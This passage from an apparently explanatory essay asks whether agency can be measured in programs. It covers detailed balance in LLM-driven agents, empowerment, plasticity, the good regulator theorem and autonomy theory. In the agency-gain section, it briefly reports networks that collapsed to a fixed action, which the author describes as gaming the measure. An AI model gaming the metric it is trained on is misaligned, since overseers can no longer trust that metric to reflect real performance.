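| Agent | Pairs of states | Measured correlation | Shuffled | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
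| Formula search | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers with digits adding up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words adding up to a multiple of 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Meaningless strings (GPT-5 nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

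In the last two rows, the model predicts a number and a random generator turns it into the next string, so the states have no meaning for the model to use. The GPT-5 nano version of this agent also failed the loop test. The contrast suggests that agents tend towards detailed balance when the states are meaningful, but every measured correlation falls short of the ideal, and two tasks had very few pairs.

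The correlation of 0.92 also covers only pairs of formulas with observed transitions in both directions, about one in fifteen of all connected pairs. For the rest, the data can only show that the missing transition was rare. Song and colleagues found this mostly compatible with the fitted potential, but that is a much weaker test.

The agents are also unusually simple. The word agent receives only its current word, whereas a typical LLM-driven agent adds each result to a growing transcript. If the whole transcript is the state, the agent never returns to an earlier state, so no transition has a reverse to compare it with.

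Later work supports parts of the picture. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence fifty times, feeding each answer back as the next input. When the models always chose the most probable next word or word fragment, they usually ended up repeating one sentence or alternating between a few. This independently confirms that models can settle into a small set of states, but Geng and colleagues did not compare transitions with their reverses. Song and Zhu, who both worked on the original study, did make that comparison and found that the correlation rose during training on the safety tests. In another model, Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation started at only 0.10 and reached 0.51, so the tendency is not equally strong in every model before training.

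### Reversibility without heat

For a physical system in contact with a heat bath, the fitted potential would also be related to heat. The logarithm of the ratio of a transition's probability to that of its reverse would equal the heat released divided by kT, a relation physicists call local detailed balance. The word agent's potential has no such connection to heat. The drop of 4.7 units when the agent moves from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE describes only the probabilities of that move and its reverse.

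*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) makes the same separation for entropy production, which measures how irreversible a physical process is. The version for language models compares the probability a model gives to a text it generated with the probability it gives to the same text in reverse. Sagawa assumes no heat bath and notes that the result does not directly measure the heat of the hardware. In experiments with GPT-2, when Sagawa reversed the order of the words, the measure mainly reflected that the reversed text was ungrammatical. Reversing the order of whole sentences instead tended to give higher values for passages that described causes and effects in order.

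Other language models had written those passages, and Taguchi (2026) objects in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* that the measure therefore loses its zero point. If a model scores texts it generated itself, the average cannot be negative, and zero means that the process is reversible. No theorem guarantees this for a single text from another source. Taguchi compared each passage with all 24 possible orders of its four sentences. Causal order accounted for only 8 to 15 per cent of how much the original order stood out. The rest arose simply because the passage had been written in that order.

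The objection does not affect Song and colleagues, who measured transitions that their agents themselves produced. But it shows that a formula can still be applied to software even when a value of zero no longer means what it did in thermodynamics.

### A random walk and a patrol

Even if an agent satisfies detailed balance perfectly, it may not be pursuing anything. Suppose a marker on a three-by-three board always moves to a neighbouring square at random. A corner has two neighbours, a side square three and the centre four. In the long run, the marker spends time on each square in proportion to that square's number of neighbours. It is in a given corner 2/24 of the time and moves from there to a particular side square with probability 1/2, so this move makes up 1/24 of all moves. The reverse move makes up 3/24 × 1/3, which is also 1/24, as detailed balance requires.

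The same calculation works for every pair of neighbouring squares, and for a random walk on any undirected graph, meaning a network whose links can be followed equally well in both directions. The potential of a square is minus the logarithm of its number of neighbours. With enough data, its correlation with the transition ratios would be 1. The marker's rule contains no preference for any square, but the marker visits the centre twice as often as any one corner, as if the centre attracted it.

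An agent can also pursue a goal and break detailed balance. Suppose a robot guards four rooms arranged in a ring. It inspects them in order, and if someone locks a door, it takes a detour and then resumes its round. It goes from room A to room B on every round and almost never from B to A. If it moves in the wrong direction one time in a hundred, a full circuit in the right direction is about 96 million times as probable as one in the wrong direction. No potential can describe this motion, because it would have to fall from each room to the next and still return to its starting value after a full circuit. Adding the time since each room's last inspection to the state does not restore detailed balance, because these times also cycle in one direction.

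Breaking detailed balance is not a sign of agency either. On a grid whose opposite edges are joined, a glider in the Game of Life travels in one direction forever, although it has no stored goal. The grid-world planner satisfies detailed balance trivially, because it stays at its goal once it gets there, so in the long run it makes no moves that could differ in frequency from their reverses.

Song and Zhu produced a milder version of the patrol case by changing how they rewarded the safety-testing model. At first, the reward depended only on which test the model chose next. They then added rewards for particular moves, so a test's reward could also depend on the test before it. Training still increased the average reward. But as these extra rewards grew, the correlation at the end of training fell from 0.78 to 0.46, meaning that a potential described the model's behaviour less well.

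### What a potential adds to a utility function

One advantage of a potential over a utility function is that many sets of transition probabilities have no potential, whereas some utility function can be found to fit any behaviour. The 645 words of GPT-5 nano form 207,690 pairs. If detailed balance held exactly, 645 values of the potential, one per word, would determine the ratio of forward to backward transition probabilities for every connected pair. A potential that fits therefore compresses the behaviour and can predict ratios that nobody has measured.

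What the potential does not reveal is why the agent prefers some states. Suppose an agent moves between states according to Ortega and Braun's formula, with U(f) the utility of arriving at f, and its default policy has a potential V₀ of its own. Its new potential is then

V(f) = V₀(f) − βU(f) − log Z(f)

where Z(f) depends on the utilities of the states that the agent can reach from f. The default and the utilities are merged into a single number. If all utilities are zero, V equals V₀, which is the situation of the random marker.

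Reading a potential as a goal would be misleading in the word task, because the instructions made every valid word equally good, yet ATTITUDE lay 4.7 units below PERSONAL. In the formula search, Song and colleagues found that the language model's own tendency matched the aim of improving the fit only while the formulas were poor. The steepness of the potential doesn't measure motivation either. Song and colleagues calculate that the potential becomes about n times as steep if an agent generates several candidates and accepts a word only when at least n of them agree, provided the individual transitions are improbable.

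Song and colleagues suggest that language models may learn potential functions rather than sets of rules and strategies. Detailed balance cannot show whether this is true, because it restricts the pattern of behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. A simple rule can also produce a potential, as the random marker shows.

An experimenter can better separate a default from a goal by changing what earns points. If new instructions gave points only for PERSONAL, an agent that pursued points would start to favour that word, while an agent with only a habit of producing ATTITUDE would keep producing it. A potential fitted to the old transitions cannot predict which will happen. Ortega and Braun's formula can yield a prediction because it keeps p₀ and U separate, and Song and Zhu's training experiments tested predictions of this kind.

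## Can agency be measured by flows of information alone?

Unlike heat and temperature, which need a stand-in, mutual information can be applied directly to a program. It is defined for any two variables with a joint probability distribution, whether they describe molecules or squares on a simulated board. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure agency, or some part of it, by the information that flows between a system and its surroundings.

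### Empowerment on a grid

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry to its later observations:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the agent's sensor readings afterwards, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. This maximum is the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's actuators, through the world, to its sensors.

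Suppose a marker on a board can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and its sensor reports its exact square. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but away from the edges these lead to only 13 different squares. If all 25 were used equally often, the final square would carry 3.54 bits of information about the actions, because five of the sequences lead back to the start. Using just one sequence for each square, all 13 equally often, raises this to its maximum of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, which is the marker's empowerment. From a corner it can reach only six squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

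Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that in any deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. In a ten-by-ten maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

The result depends heavily on the sensor. If the marker's sensor reports only whether its square is black or white, there are two possible readings, so empowerment cannot exceed 1 bit however far the marker travels. If the sensor gets the colour wrong one time in ten, the limit falls to 0.53 bits. If every square within reach is white, empowerment is zero, although the marker can move as freely as before. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of what to sense explicit by including a term in the definition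 that selects which parts of the future state count.

A sensor can also report too much. If it records every action the marker has taken, all 25 sequences produce different readings, and empowerment is 4.64 bits even if walls surround the marker. An LLM-driven agent has such a sensor, because its next input contains the text it has just written. Its empowerment, measured on the whole transcript, would be large even if none of its tools worked.

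Empowerment also does not depend on which program chooses the moves, because it is a maximum over all possible ways of choosing them. The grid-world planner, a program that moves at random and a program that always stays put all have 3.70 bits of empowerment on the same open square. Empowerment measures the opportunities that a position offers to whatever controls the marker, so it cannot be used to identify which of these controllers is an agent.

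### Finding an individual's boundary

To calculate empowerment, someone must already have decided where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, try to find this boundary from measurements. They define an individual as a collection of variables that carries information from its past into its future. If S is the present state of a candidate, S′ its next state and E the present state of everything else, their three main measures are

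A* = I(S′; S), A = I(S′; S | E), nC = I(S′; E | S)

Organismal individuality, A*, measures how well the candidate's present state predicts its next state. Colonial individuality, A, measures how much the candidate's present state improves a prediction of its next state when the environment's state is already known. Environmental determination, nC, measures how much the environment's state improves the prediction when the candidate's present state is already known. Suppose the candidate's present state S and the environment's state E are independent fair random bits, and the candidate's next state S′ is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither bit alone predicts S′, so A* is zero, but together they determine it, so A and nC are both one bit.

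Krakauer and colleagues propose finding the boundary by adding variables to the candidate one at a time. If individuality rises and environmental determination falls, the new variable probably belongs to the individual.

In a running program, the variables would be parts of its memory. One example is the planner's record of the marker's position. The next position depends on the plan, so adding the plan improves prediction and reduces the influence from outside. If the program also contains an unrelated counter that cycles through eight values from a random start, adding the counter raises A* by three bits but leaves nC unchanged, so the second condition excludes it. This result is sensible because the procedure groups the position with the plan that controls it.

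But the same measures favour memory that does nothing. If the program picks a random 64-bit encryption key when it starts and never changes it, the key predicts its own future perfectly. Its A* is 64 bits and its nC is zero, whereas the marker's position on an eight-by-eight board can contribute at most six bits. Krakauer and colleagues accept that something wholly insensitive to its environment is not really adaptive. They suggest that the individual also needs some form of error correction, such as homeostasis, which keeps certain variables within limits despite disturbance. The three measures do not capture this requirement. Krakauer and colleagues also note that A* and A never fall as a candidate grows, so a precise boundary requires a penalty on size, which they leave open.

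The method also has trouble with moving patterns, because it compares a fixed set of variables from one step to the next, and a glider soon leaves the cells it started in. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, instead follows regions that can move. A later region continues an earlier one if their contents determine each other up to a few bits at each step, and if most alterations to the earlier region can be recovered from the later one. A glider might well fail this test, because most changes to its cells destroy it, and different changes can leave the same debris.

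Doubrovinski also proves that no measurement of a run by itself can determine what the individuals are. In the proof, each cell stores two bits. Under one rule nothing changes, while under the other the first bit stays in place and the second moves one cell to the right at every step. If all the second bits start at 0, the two rules produce the same run. Suppose this run contains two copies of a pattern, and someone changes a second bit in the left-hand copy. Under the first rule the change stays there, but under the second it travels to the other copy. Whether the copies can affect each other therefore depends on what would happen in runs that did not occur. Another statistical approach draws the boundary at a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside independent.

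### Plasticity, the counterpart of empowerment

An agent should respond to the world as well as influence it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure this response as plasticity, the information that flows from observations to actions. If the agent acts first in each round, its plasticity in a particular environment is

Σ I(O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁)

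summed over the rounds i. Each term measures how much the earlier observations reveal about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. A program that plays a fixed sequence of moves has zero plasticity. For a particular agent, they define empowerment by a similar sum in the opposite direction, from actions to observations, using the agent's actual behaviour.

In this framework, an agent is a rule that turns histories into actions, and an environment is a rule that turns histories into observations. The definitions are symmetric, so either side can be treated as the agent. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In poker, for example, one player's influence on the other's play is the same quantity as the other player's responsiveness to the first.

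The two quantities also limit each other. Over the same period, they add up to the mutual information between all the actions and all the observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations in each round, this total is at most ten bits over ten rounds. An agent that fully determines everything it observes therefore cannot learn anything new from the environment.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. An LLM-driven agent meets this condition because its tool calls depend on earlier results and affect later ones. The source-reading program does not meet it if the game ends with its move. The other program's code influences that move, but the source-reading program observes nothing afterwards, so its empowerment is zero. A thermostat in a draughty room meets the condition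 because it responds to the temperature and changes it.

Because of this symmetry, if the thermostat's plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, so are the room's, and the room counts as an agent too. That is right for two poker players but strange for a room. The criterion can detect interaction in both directions but, by construction, not which side is the agent. High plasticity also doesn't show that a system learns. Csaky points out that it may only reflect fast reactions, and suggests also reporting how much the system updates itself.

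### Agency gain and the fixed action

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) studies a more practical measure in a small neural network. The network predicted a four-channel signal, and its action changed one of the channels. Two predictors received the network's internal state, but only one also received the action. The measure, called agency gain, is the squared error of the predictor without the action minus that of the predictor with it.

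Suppose a fair coin sets an action to +1 or −1, which adds +2 or −2 to an otherwise known signal. The informed predictor, which sees the action, makes no error. The uninformed predictor can do no better than guess that the action adds zero, so its squared error is 4. Agency gain is the difference between the two errors, which is also 4. If the action is always +1, both predictors learn to expect +2 and agency gain is zero. Agency gain is therefore higher when the action varies in ways the uninformed predictor cannot anticipate, even if that variation is random.

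Ye therefore added a second test, which replaces the informed predictor's action input with zero and measures how many times larger its error becomes. By Ye's definition, a system has agency if its agency gain is positive and this error ratio is clearly above 1. Ye then compared three ways of choosing actions, each with five random starting points. One tried four candidate actions at every step and took the one on which the predictors disagreed most. The other two used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step, to directly increase agency gain in one case and the disagreement in the other.

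| How the network chose actions | Share of error removed by knowing the action | Similarity of successive actions (1 = fixed) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying four candidates | 84.1% | 0.78 | 16.6 |
| Gradient descent on agency gain | −4.9% | 0.995 | 16.3 |
| Gradient descent on disagreement | 0.4% | 1.00 | 141.5 |

Both networks trained by gradient descent collapsed to a nearly fixed action. Ye describes this as gaming the measure, but agency gain ended near zero, so the training failed even by that measure. One likely explanation is that pushing the action to an extreme raises agency gain only until the uninformed predictor learns to predict it. The error ratio was misleading because it was highest for one of the collapsed networks, whose informed predictor had come to rely on the constant action and made large errors when it received zero instead.

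Ye also found that the network could use information about an action without keeping a clear record of it. The network compensated for its actions when predicting the signal, but a simple readout of its internal state detected only 12.3 per cent of the moments just after it had acted. Adding a running trace of recent actions to the network's input raised this to 56.5 per cent. A positive agency gain is therefore not evidence that a system represents itself as acting.

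### Where the probabilities come from

All these measures need probabilities. For a deterministic program, as for the glider on a fully known grid, someone has to choose a distribution over inputs or starting states. If we know the eight-value counter starts at 3, its A* is zero, but if all eight starting values are equally likely, the same code has an A* of three bits. Krakauer and colleagues accordingly include a starting distribution in their formal model.

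Plasticity also depends on such a choice. Suppose a wall blocks either the left or the right corridor, and the planner looks at the map and takes the open one. Its plasticity is zero on either fixed map, as Abel and colleagues prove for every deterministic environment. If the wall is equally likely to be in either corridor, plasticity is one bit, and if it is nine times as likely to be in one as in the other, plasticity is 0.47 bits. Listing both maps as possible environments without assigning them probabilities still gives zero, because the definition takes the largest value for any single environment in the list.

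Agency gain has a related difficulty. If a program's action is a fixed function of its internal state, a perfect predictor that knows the state can compute the action. Giving it the action then adds no information, so agency gain is zero. A positive value for such a program depends on the limits of the predictor that isn't given the action.

Defenders of empowerment can reasonably reply that their measure does not depend on how often a program happens to take each action. Salge and colleagues define it by interventions, in which an experimenter sets the action freely and sees what follows, and the maximisation then picks the distribution over actions. In the two-step example, the calculation only requires counting 13 squares. Abel and colleagues likewise suggest thinking of plasticity in terms of possible interventions on the environment. They add that an agent with limited memory may find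 a deterministic environment unpredictable, so a version of plasticity based on its internal states could be above zero.

Doubrovinski replaces entropy with algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. This measure applies to a single run and requires no probability distribution over histories. But the test for whether one region influences another still considers all possible alterations of the first region. Doubrovinski shows that, up to small constants, the result matches the ordinary information measure when every alteration is treated as equally likely.

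These replies remove the need for observed frequencies, but they still require a set of alternatives. In many programs, the code suggests which alternatives to use. The planner's movement function accepts five commands, so those are the natural interventions. The Game of Life has no such list for a glider, and an experimenter who may change any cell will get different results from one who may change only the cells around the glider. The measures can describe a program together with a range of inputs or interventions, but they can't be calculated from a single deterministic run alone.

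### Influence without a goal

The other difficulty is that being able to influence the world is not the same as having a goal. The planner and a program that avoids the goal square have the same empowerment whenever their markers are on the same square. If the goal is in a corner, the planner finishes with 2.58 bits of empowerment, while a program that maximised empowerment would stay in the open. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that such a program will not seek out a goal that offers few options.

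Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make the gap precise. They consider a person with one of several possible goals, and define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal and the path that events take. They prove that

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

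where the floor rises with the person's chances of attaining each goal. Each quantity can be large while the one to its left is zero.

Suppose someone wants to open one of two doors. One control panel turns ten lamps on or off but does not affect the doors, while another opens whichever door the person chooses. The first panel gives ten bits of empowerment and the second gives one, but only the second helps the person open the door they want. If an engineer swaps the wires so that each button opens the wrong door, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, an observer can still infer the goal from the result. Goal revelation therefore remains one bit, even though the person never succeeds. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

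Salge and colleagues reply that empowerment leaves out goals on purpose. People would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it prepares them for tasks they cannot foresee. Empowerment is meant to capture this preparedness. Salge and colleagues also suggest that evolution may have produced organisms that act as if they maximised empowerment when they have no more specific goal, though they say existing work has not yet established this hypothesis.

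The reply justifies empowerment as a motive for an agent, but not as a definition of one. A program that always moves to the square with the most empowerment has something like a goal, but that goal comes from its rule for choosing moves. A marker that lands on the same square at random has the same empowerment without any such rule. Semantic information counts only the information a system needs to survive. It would add a standard for which information is relevant, but only for systems that can fail to survive.

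Empowerment can still rule out some claims about what a program can achieve. If a program reliably brings about whichever of eight mutually exclusive outcomes a user names, its actions must be able to carry at least three bits to the result. No program, however sophisticated, can do this through a control panel with a capacity of only two bits.

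## Does a program that holds a variable steady have a goal of its own?

Measures of information flow can show how much a program influences its surroundings, but not what it is trying to achieve. Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that began in the 1940s, approached goals through regulation. Bodies regulate their temperature, which is an example of homeostasis, and data centres regulate the number of queued jobs. If regulation were enough for having a goal, many ordinary programs would have one. A long tradition in biology and philosophy denies that it is enough, because a regulator can pursue a target that makes no difference to the regulator itself.

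### A machine that rewires itself

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the name "essential variables" to those on which an animal's life depends, such as its body temperature. An animal will die if one of these stays outside its limits for long. Ordinary reactions, such as shivering, deal with most disturbances, but sometimes a reaction is wrong for the surroundings and drives the variable further out. Ashby proposed that crossing a limit then triggers a change in how the animal reacts, and that such changes continue until the variable stays within its limits. He called a system with this extra layer of control "ultrastable".

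In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine to demonstrate the idea. Each of its four units had a magnet that moved a needle, and currents from all four units pushed each magnet to one side or the other. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, when an experimenter disturbed the machine, it changed its own structure step by step and came to rest only when its behaviour kept the critical variable within limits.

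A few lines of code can do the same for one variable x. At every step the program multiplies x by a number a, and x must stay between −1 and 1. If x starts at 0.2 and a is 1.5, x crosses the limit after four steps. The program then sets x to the limit and draws a new value of a at random between −2 and 2. Any value between −1 and 1 makes x shrink, so the program finds a stable rule after two draws on average, without calculating which rules are stable.

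The variable that such a system regulates may differ from the goal an observer would attribute to it. Di Paolo (2006) describes a light-seeking robot that adapted after its left and right visual inputs were swapped. The essential variables it regulated were the activity levels of its individual artificial neurons, but anyone watching would have said its goal was to reach the light.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

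The homeostat finds a stable behaviour by trial and error, which suggests that a regulator need not know anything about what it regulates. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They took their theorem to show that a brain must build models of its environment to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

In the theorem, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. For example, suppose mornings are cold or mild with equal probability. On a cold morning, a room reaches 20 degrees with the heating on and 10 with it off. On a mild morning, it reaches 30 with the heating on and 20 with it off. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the Shannon entropy of the outcome.

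Consider a regulator that leaves the heating off on mild mornings and tosses a coin on cold ones. The room is at 20 degrees three-quarters of the time, and the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy, so the regulator would do better to heat on every cold morning, which brings the entropy to zero. By the same reasoning, no optimal regulator ever mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this randomness is unnecessary. Without it, the action is a function of the state:

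R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby count any regulator of this kind as a model of the system.

Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* that the theorem does not require a good regulator to contain anything like a map or a simulation, although readers often think it does. The proof lets the regulator observe S directly and counts it as a model if its action is a function of S. A device that copies its input would therefore qualify. So would one that always takes the same action, if that action happened to be optimal, because a constant is a function of S. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledge that an optimal regulator with unnecessary complexity need not be a model at all.

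The word "good" is also misleading. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C). This thermostat is as good, in the theorem's sense, as one that keeps the room comfortable, because the entropy of the outcome is very low.

In the discussion of that article, Richard Kennaway objects that an ordinary thermostat doesn't fit the theorem's diagram, because it measures the outcome, the room's temperature, rather than the weather. Conant and Ashby knew of this distinction and illustrated it with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat when the blood cools, but it can act only after the error has occurred. Usually the cow's skin detects cold air first, and its body warms up before the blood has cooled. They considered this method superior because in principle it can prevent the error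 entirely.

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. The regulator stores some of the information it receives about the system, and only later receives its task. Suppose the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in the probabilities of S would change the best action in at least one of them. Then the smallest memory that permits optimal performance must hold exactly those probabilities. Such a memory can reasonably be called a model, but the result requires a variety of tasks that a thermostat never faces.

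### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Control theorists have their own version of the claim, the internal model principle. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what it assumes. Suppose a website's traffic repeats exactly every 24 hours, and a program switches machines on and off to keep the job queue at its target. The principle assumes that, from any starting point, the program eventually gets the queue to the target and keeps it there. It also assumes that the program then no longer reacts to the queue and simply follows a schedule of 24 steps. If μ assigns a step of the schedule to each hour of traffic, then

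μ(next hour) = the step after μ(this hour)

In this precise sense, the schedule models the traffic.

Baltieri and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold widely. If traffic varies at random, the program has to keep reacting to the queue, so it never settles into a fixed schedule. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to justify a further assumption, that each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system. Without it, the principle implies only that the controller models the combined system of environment, queue and controller, not that it models the environment itself.

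The same researchers remove these assumptions in a later paper. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, begin with an observer who chooses which combinations of agent and environment states are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if, among the acceptable combinations, there is a set K that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each state x of the agent, the observer can then attribute a belief:

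belief(x) = all environment states y for which (x, y) is in K

Suppose a thermostat switches off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and its room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat and the room go through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. While the heating is on, the belief attributed to the thermostat is "19 or 20", so after another minute of heating the room must be at 20 or 21. If the reading is 20, that rules out 21 and the heating stays on, so the belief remains "19 or 20", which is consistent with the reading. If the reading is 21, the thermostat switches off and the belief becomes "20 or 21". Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs constructed this way always change consistently with the evidence, although the agent may forget some of it.

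The theorem applies to every good regulator, but the model it attributes to a regulator can be trivial. A doorstop regulates the position of a door and has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue.

The theorem also doesn't determine what the goal is. If the four combinations lie between 19 and 21 degrees, they also lie below 30 degrees, so the thermostat is an equally good regulator for either goal. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer supplies the goal, whether as a robot's designer or as a biologist with a hypothesis about an organism's evolution. They mention that the choice might be less arbitrary if the acceptable states were those in which the system still exists. An animal would then have the goal of keeping a suitable body temperature, but the thermostat would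 not have the goal of warming the room, since it still exists at 5 degrees.

### One formula for a body and a job queue

Theories of learning raise the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that bring numerical rewards, and a programmer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the animal's needs instead. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* summarises their theory, each regulated variable is one dimension of a space, and the animal's internal state is a point in it. The drive D is the distance from that point to the set point. The reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive:

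reward = D(before) − D(after)

If an animal with a set point of 37 °C cools from 38.5 to 37.5, its distance from the set point falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the reward is 1. Suppose a program that manages a server has a set point of 100 queued jobs, enough to keep the machines busy without long delays. It starts another machine, and the queue falls from 250 to 150. Measured in hundreds of jobs, the distance also falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the reward is the same. If the temperature then overshoots to 36, or the queue to zero, the reward is −0.5 in both cases.

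Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. The core of the connection is simple algebra. Suppose the learner multiplies each later reward by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. If D₀ is the present distance and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later ones, the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

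The learner can no longer change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all the later distances small.

This also explains why it can be worth moving away from the set point in advance. Suppose the queue is at its target of 100 and a sale will soon bring a rush of orders. If the program starts extra machines now, the queue drops to 50 and then returns to 100 when the orders arrive. If it waits, the queue stays at 100 and then jumps to 300. With γ at 0.9, the discounted distances over these two steps are 0.5 for starting early and 1.8 for waiting, so starting early is better even though its first reward is negative. The cow does the same when its body warms up before its blood has cooled.

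The mathematics does not require a living body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to artificial agents and treats the dynamics of the body as part of the agent's environment. The theory's terms therefore apply unchanged to software. But for the same reason, the theory cannot explain why body temperature would matter to an animal in a way that the queue does not matter to a program.

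### Why a norm might need self-production

The objection to the thermostat's goal applies to the server program too. An engineer chose the target of 100 jobs, and if the queue grew to 10,000, customers would suffer but the program would keep running as before.

Autonomy theorists, who ground agency in the way organisms produce and maintain themselves, explain the difference through organisational closure. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes close enough for reactions to take place, and those reactions produce the molecules that repair the membrane. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others call structures like these constraints, meaning that they channel faster processes while remaining relatively stable. Closure means that the processes also rebuild the constraints that channel them. The cell still takes in food and energy, so it isn't materially closed.

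The argument from closure to norms depends on decay. Membranes and enzymes break down, so a cell that stops replacing them falls apart. Some processes therefore help the cell continue and others harm it, regardless of any observer. A hammer's function, however, comes from the people who make and use it. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, and argue that we cannot identify the source of a norm from stability alone. They also draw on Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) to argue that closure requires more than a circular chain of causes, such as a thermostat's feedback loop. The system must help produce the constraints on which its own persistence depends.

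Ashby's homeostat fails this test too. It rewires itself, but it doesn't make its own magnets or coils, and a needle stuck at its limit doesn't threaten the machine's existence. The homeostat searches for stability the way an animal does, but it doesn't face the danger that makes the animal's search necessary.

### What *A Matter of Time* requires of machines

López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that other theories often treat as one. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints. It is goal-directed if its organisation favours states in which it can survive. Agency also requires anticipation, through an internal structure that the system itself produces and revises. An open-ended system can change which variables, sensors and actions matter to it. The server program anticipates the sale, but its designers supplied the variables, the sensor and the standard of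 success, so López-Díaz and Gershenson would count its anticipation as ordinary predictive control.

They propose several measures, though none is yet an established test. One, the semantic closure index, concerns the parts that connect signals to their consequences:

index = Σ W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i) / Σ W(i)

Here W(i) is the importance of part i for the system's viability. The term internal(i) is 1 if the system itself maintains the part and 0 otherwise, and functional(i) is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts sensing or control.

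Suppose we give equal weight to three parts of the server program: the counter that measures the queue, the rule that compares the count with 100, and the command that starts a machine. Engineers maintain all three, so the index is 0. If the program could detect damage to the rule and rebuild it, the index would be 1/3. But if we draw the boundary around the whole company, including its engineers, the index is 1. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that any claim of closure is relative to a stated boundary, and they recommend repeating the analysis with other plausible boundaries. They also propose interrupting a constraint to see whether the system restores it.

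The weights are another problem in this example because, strictly, they should reflect how much each part contributes to the program's viability. If the program keeps running whatever happens to the queue, all three weights are zero and the index is undefined. Using equal weights assumes that the program's viability depends on these parts, which is the point in dispute.

López-Díaz and Gershenson conclude that a trained language model on its own lacks closure, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors or standards of viability. In their provisional comparison of systems, it has the same profile as a virus outside its host. But a language model could become part of a larger system that maintained itself, and the larger system would then be the candidate for agency. They use the word "neomachine" for a constructed system that partly produces its own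 means of sensing and control.

They call their theory "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding". An agent can be made of something other than living cells, but it must still regenerate its constraints materially. A purely computational agent cannot do this by itself, however well it regulates. Only a physical system that included the computer could. This conclusion is stronger than "current programs are not autonomous", and it holds only if regeneration has to be material, so that a pattern that rebuilds itself inside a program would not count.

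### Evolution and sacrifice

The fact that an engineer chose a program's set point does not show that the program lacks a goal of its own. No animal chose its own body temperature either, since natural selection shaped the mechanisms that regulate it long before the animal was born. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, organisms would have no goals of their own.

Autonomy theorists can answer that the norm depends on the system's present organisation, not its history. A cell needs its membrane now, regardless of how its ancestors evolved. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise ground purpose in what a part contributes to the organisation that sustains it, and they allow that a synthetic system could be an agent. This is a good answer, but it means autonomy theorists can no longer object to the server program on the grounds that it was designed. They can still object that missing the target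 does not threaten the program.

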